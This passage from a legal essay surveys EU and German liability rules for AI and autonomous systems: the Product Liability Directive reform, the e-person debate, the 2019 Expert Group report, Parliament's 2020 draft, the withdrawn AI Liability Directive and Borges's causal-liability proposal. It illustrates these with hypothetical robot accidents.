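Member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement the Directive. The German justice ministry presented a draft on 11 September 2025, according to *Product liability extended*, a notice from the German chambers of commerce (DIHK). The chambers expect people to become more willing to sue. The federal government submitted its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) to the Bundestag in February. The first reading followed on 4 March (PwC Deutschland, *Einführung der Produkthaftung für Software*, 2026). Hausding's *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) gives 8 October as the date of the final vote, and the governing coalition's press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), confirms that the Bundestag passed the law that week.

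Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the new law applies from 9 December 2026. It covers apps, cloud services and AI systems, but not open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business. Injured people may also be able to claim from importers, suppliers, fulfilment companies and online platforms, which matters most if the manufacturer is outside the EU. The bill also abolished the liability caps, according to *Reform des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a presentation by BVMed, the German medical technology association.

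If a company put the woman's robot into service in November 2026, the old rules would still apply to an accident in 2030, and she would have to prove the defect without the new presumptions. The new rules might apply if an update in the meantime had altered the robot so substantially that it counted as a new product.

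## What did EU experts and lawmakers decide, and where did Borges stand?

EU lawmakers have reformed product liability, but they have never made the operators of autonomous systems liable without fault. An expert group that included Borges recommended such strict liability for risky machines in 2019, and the European Parliament drafted a regulation along those lines in 2020. The Commission instead proposed helping claimants prove claims based on fault. Borges had found this proposal inadequate before the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

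### The electronic person

In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics by 396 votes to 123. It asked the Commission to draft liability rules and to consider ideas including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, a special legal status for the most sophisticated robots. These "electronic persons" (e-persons) would themselves owe damages for the harm they caused.

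Christiane Wendehorst, who sat on the Expert Group with Borges, describes the background to this idea in an essay for research managers. Wendehorst (2020) writes that software now performs functions we associate with human thought and often learns them from data, so nobody can fully predict what it will do. If no person decided that a robot should turn left, it may seem natural to hold the robot responsible, and the law already treats companies as persons. An e-person with its own money would also give an injured pedestrian an obvious defendant, so she would not have to find out which of several firms controlled the machine.

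Gunther Teubner's *Digitale Rechtssubjekte* (2018) starts from how people already treat software agents, as actors whose decisions count. Teubner sees a separate risk in those decisions, but he would give the software only as much legal capacity as its role requires, rather than make it a full legal person. For instance, it could count as an assistant, and the person who uses it would be liable for its wrongful decisions.

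Many robotics and legal experts opposed the e-person in a 2018 open letter to the Commission because they thought Parliament had overestimated what robots could do. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies' *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019) rejects the idea for a more practical reason, that a person without assets cannot pay damages. If a driverless car were liable in place of its operator, somebody would have to give the car money or buy insurance for it. If the money ran out, victims would try to claim from whoever benefited from the car, much as creditors sometimes try to reach the owners of a company with no assets. If the car always had enough money, victims would be no better off than under ordinary liability with insurance, and its legal personality would be a formality. The Expert Group left open whether company law might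 one day allow an AI on a board of directors.

Andrea Bertolini and Francesca Episcopo, who critiqued the report, think this rejection is too sweeping. They argue that for some types of machine, the law could require registration, minimum capital and perhaps insurance. The firms that build and run the machine would hold shares in it, receive its income and bear its losses. This would provide assets to pay damages and give victims a single defendant. A legislator could achieve much the same without creating a new kind of legal person by naming one operator and requiring it to buy insurance.

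Borges discusses the e-person in "A Legal Framework for Autonomous Systems", but his own proposal does not need one, because it always makes an existing person or company pay. His call for new legal concepts in the abstract might suggest some sympathy for the idea, though his footnotes cite the open letter and a long list of writers, including well-known opponents such as Joanna Bryson and Bernhard Koch.

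### What the Expert Group recommended

The Commission set up the Expert Group in March 2018 and divided it into two formations, one for the Product Liability Directive and one for new technologies. Borges was one of the sixteen members of the New Technologies Formation, which met ten times between June 2018 and May 2019. The Commission asked the formation whether existing liability law still suited technologies such as AI and advanced robotics, and what to change if it did not. Contracts and safety standards were outside its remit. The members tested how the law applied to self-driving cars, drones, smart homes, healthcare applications, financial algorithms and blockchains. Their report is a joint text that does not show which members argued for what.

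The Expert Group found that national laws gave victims at least basic protection, but that some victims might get no compensation even where it seemed justified. It recommended strict liability for operators of technology that people use in non-private places and that can typically cause significant harm. The group judged significance by how often the harm was likely to occur and how severe it would be. It did not think that newness alone justified strict liability for a technology.

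For the time being, the experts had in mind mainly machines of a certain weight and speed that move in public, such as vehicles, drones and delivery robots. They considered smart home appliances unsuitable, and usually stationary surgical and industrial robots too. Few people are exposed to such robots, and contracts or workers' compensation protect most of those people. But if a transport robot left its factory and hit somebody on the street, the experts thought the factory should pay even if nobody there was at fault.

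The woman whose wrist the delivery robot broke would therefore have a claim. It is harder to say whether the passer-by injured by the coffee-serving arm at the railway station would have one. The arm is stationary, like an industrial robot, but it swings into a public space, and the passer-by has no contract with anyone.

The members discussed at length whether the producer should pay, or the owner, user or keeper. As technical failures replace human errors, the producer will often be in the best position to prevent accidents. But the owner decides when and where to use the machine and benefits from it. If the producer had to pay, it would include the cost of insurance in the price, so owners would bear that cost anyway.

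The members decided that strict liability should fall on the operator, whom they defined as the person who controls the risk of the operation and benefits from it. There can be both a frontend operator, such as the owner of a self-driving car who chooses when and where to go, and a backend operator, such as the company that updates the driving software and maps. In that case, the one with more control over the risk should be liable. To avoid uncertainty, the experts wanted legislators to specify in advance which operator that is. For cars that need no driver, for example, a statute could name the provider that runs the system and enters the car in the national register.

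This is close to Borges's later position, although he keeps the producer separate from the operator. More importantly, the experts required a minimum level of danger, while the abstract of "Liability for Autonomous Systems" contains no such requirement.

For less dangerous technology, the Expert Group kept fault-based liability and spelled out the operator's duties to choose a suitable system, monitor it and maintain it. It added that an operator who uses a machine in place of a human assistant should be liable for the machine as they would be for the assistant. At first, courts would judge the machine's performance by the standard for humans. Once machines outperformed people, courts would compare it with other available machines that the operator could be expected to use.

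The effect of that rule would depend on national law. A French employer is generally liable for an employee's wrongful act at work, even if it chose and supervised the employee carefully, while a German employer can escape liability under § 831 BGB by proving such care. If the coffee arm did not count as dangerous enough for strict liability, the passer-by might have a claim in France but not in Germany.

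### Proof, insurance and compensation funds

The Expert Group concluded that victims should generally still have to prove what caused their harm, but that courts could make this easier. Courts would weigh factors such as how likely it is that the technology contributed, whether it had a known defect and how well anyone can reconstruct what happened inside it. The group also concluded that the defendant should have to disprove fault where proving it would be disproportionately difficult or expensive.

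The experts also wanted producers to build in a recording function where appropriate and proportionate. If the delivery robot had kept no record of the collision, or the company refused to hand over the record, a court would presume the facts it should have proved. An operator who had to pay because the producer had not installed a recorder could recover the money from the producer. If the robot had broken a safety rule meant to prevent this kind of accident, the burden of proof could also shift to the defendant.

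Another recommendation covers products that several firms supply together. Suppose a house burns down because its alarm failed, and either one firm's sensor or another firm's cloud service must have been responsible. If the firms marketed the two products as a package, the owner would only have to show that one of the products had caused the damage in a way that made its supplier liable. She could then claim the full amount from either firm.

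The experts were more cautious about compulsory insurance than Parliament had been in 2017. They thought it more suitable as harm became more frequent or severe and operators less able to pay for it themselves. But insurers may refuse to cover a new technology because they have no data on its accidents, and requiring insurance would then keep the technology off the market. Capping liability could help, since insurers would know the most they might have to pay.

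Compensation funds have a small role in the report. They would pay victims who have a valid claim but cannot collect, for example because the machine was uninsured or nobody can identify it. The experts also suggested that people seriously injured by hackers could receive compensation from the state, as victims of violent crime can.

Borges had covered the same subjects in "New liability concepts: The potential of insurance and compensation funds". The chapter came out of a conference in April 2018, two months before the New Technologies Formation first met. Three other members of the Formation, Ernst Karner, Bernhard Koch and Gerald Spindler, have chapters in the same part of the conference volume, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and the Internet of Things*. Its editors, Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer (2019), doubted whether strict liability was the right response to AI at all and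 asked whether the digital age needed completely new answers.

The title and placement of Borges's chapter suggest that he examined insurance and funds as possible answers of this kind, not only as a backup for victims who cannot collect. The title and placement do not show whether he recommended a larger role for insurance and funds than the Expert Group did. By 2022, his proposal centred on causal liability.

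### Were the experts too cautious?

Bertolini and Episcopo share the Expert Group's aim of compensating victims fairly but object to much of its method. They consider "AI and other emerging technologies" too broad a category for any common rule, since it includes both vacuum cleaners and trading software. They would write separate rules for each type of application, as lawmakers have done for drones. Their objection to broad categories also applies to Borges, whose category of autonomous systems is only somewhat narrower. Separate rules could reflect each machine's risks and insurance market, but people injured by a machine that lawmakers had not yet dealt with would have to wait.

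They also doubt that anyone can draw the line between high and low risk. Accident data are scarce for new machines, and updates keep changing existing ones. A faulty smart home appliance can burn down a house with guests inside, and diagnostic software can do serious harm even though it doesn't move. They don't see why victims of minor harm should get less protection, either. Borges's rule avoids the problem of drawing this line if it applies to every autonomous system, but then it covers many harmless ones.

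Bertolini and Episcopo's criticism of the rules on proof is similar to Borges's. A victim who receives the robot's data still needs an expert to interpret it, and few people will pay for one over a small claim. Bertolini and Episcopo would therefore change the conditions of liability instead of the rules of evidence. They would presume both the defect and the causal link, and let the producer or operator rebut the presumption. Borges goes further on the defect, which he would drop as a condition of liability, but he doesn't go further on causation.

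Bertolini and Episcopo also complain that the report adds potential defendants without explaining how their liability relates to the producer's. After a crash, the victim might have to consider suing the carmaker, a navigation provider, the owner and the person in the driver's seat. She would probably sue the owner, who is the easiest to find but may have the least money. Bertolini and Episcopo want the law to name one party for her to sue.

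### Parliament's draft regulation of 2020

The European Parliament cannot formally introduce EU legislation, but it can ask the Commission to do so. In October 2020 it used this power to submit its own very detailed proposal, as Blickpunkt Brüssel (2022), a German bulletin on EU affairs, explains. The resolution included the full text of a draft regulation. Parliament had dropped the idea of electronic persons and stated that AI systems have no legal personality.

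The draft adopted the distinction between frontend and backend operators but made them jointly liable, so the victim would not have to work out who had more control. Operators of high-risk systems, to be listed in an annex, would have to carry insurance and would be liable without fault unless force majeure had caused the harm. Operators of all other systems would be liable only if they were at fault, but they would have to prove that they were not at fault.

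Parliament's draft capped strict liability at €2 million for death and injury and €1 million for damage to property and certain economic losses caused by intangible harm. The caps applied to each operation of a system, so victims of the same accident would have to share the capped amount. The caps were low by German standards. The pedestrian hit by the self-driving car needs €3 million, which the keeper owes her under the Road Traffic Act. Under the draft she would have received at most €2 million without proving fault. The draft might have left her worse off, because it was to prevail over conflicting national rules on strict liability.

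### The AI Liability Directive

The Commission did not adopt Parliament's draft. In September 2022 it proposed the AI Liability Directive alongside the new Product Liability Directive. *Artificial intelligence liability directive* (Madiega, 2023), a briefing from Parliament's research service, explains that the Commission wanted people harmed by AI to have the same protection as people harmed by other technologies. According to *KI-Haftung* (Kullas and Harta, 2024), the proposed AI Liability Directive covered only non-contractual claims based on fault.

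Article 3 would have allowed courts to order the disclosure of evidence about a high-risk AI system. The claimant would first have had to ask the company for the evidence and show that her claim was plausible. The European Commission explained in its questions and answers on the proposal that disclosure would help victims find out whom to sue and what went wrong, and that courts would protect trade secrets. If a company she had sued ignored the order, the court would presume that the company had breached the duty of care in question, but the company could rebut this presumption.

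Article 4 dealt with causation. Even if a claimant proves that a company was careless, she may be unable to show that its carelessness made the AI behave as it did. The court would presume this link if three conditions were met:

- The defendant had breached a duty of care meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The breach had probably influenced what the AI did or failed to do.
- The AI's behaviour had caused the damage.

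For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption applied only if the court considered the link excessively difficult to prove. The defendant could always rebut the presumption.

Suppose again that an engineer had skipped a test that would have revealed the fault in the delivery robot. If the robot was a high-risk system, the woman could obtain the test records to prove the breach of duty. She would not have to explain how the missing test led the software to mistake her for a shadow. The court would presume that link only if there was a breach. The Commission stressed that it was not reversing the burden of proof, as Taylor Wessing (2022) notes, because it did not want to expose AI companies to greater liability risks that might hold back innovation.

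The best evidence of Borges's view is still the abstract of his April 2023 article, in which he finds that the proposals leave the substantive gap open. In a lecture that December, he described the AI Act as a reference point for other laws, citing the AI Liability Directive as an example. The duty to disclose applied only to systems that the Act classified as high-risk, and Borges estimated that most AI systems face no requirements under the Act. His estimate implies that most victims could not have used the duty to disclose, but this is an inference, not a criticism he is known to have made.

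The proposals lead to different results where a careful company's machine injures somebody and nobody can prove a defect.

| Proposal | Delivery robot breaks a wrist | Coffee arm causes injuries costing €3 million |
|---|---|---|
| Expert Group, 2019 | The operator pays | Uncertain, because the arm is stationary but reaches into a public space |
| Parliament, 2020 | The operator pays if the annex lists such robots | The operator pays up to €2 million if the annex lists such arms |
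| Commission, 2022 | The woman gets nothing | The passer-by gets nothing |
| Borges, 2022 | The operator pays, or the producer if it has the central role | The same, and his abstract mentions no cap |

The Commission had not ruled out strict liability. Its proposal would have required a review five years after the deadline for national implementation to consider liability without fault for the operators of certain AI systems, together with compulsory insurance. Philipp Hacker, a German law professor, still considered the whole approach half-hearted. In *The European AI Liability Directives* (2022), he called for a single regulation with the same rules in every member state.

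In its February 2025 work programme, the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and would assess whether to make another proposal or take a different approach. Axel Voss, the German MEP who had drafted the 2020 resolution and was responsible for the directive in the legal affairs committee, opposed the withdrawal. The Commission gave a political reason, which does not address Borges's point about the gap. The withdrawal also removed the planned review of strict liability.

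### The 2025 study for Parliament

In July 2025 the European Parliament's legal affairs committee received *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study it had commissioned from Bertolini. The study recommends strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator responsible. This would give victims a single defendant, which Bertolini and Episcopo had found missing from the Expert Group's report. The proposal is also meant to prevent member states from developing different rules, which is likely if each fills the gap on its own.

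Borges and the study both favour liability without fault and treat the operator as the natural starting point. They differ on scope, because Borges's abstract does not limit causal liability to high-risk systems. They may also differ on the number of defendants. Under the study's proposal, a passenger injured in a driverless taxi could sue only one company, which could then try to recover the money from others. If Borges wants the producer to be liable alongside the operator, the passenger could sue either, which would help if one was insolvent.

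The study does not bind Parliament, and Parliament would still need a proposal from the Commission.
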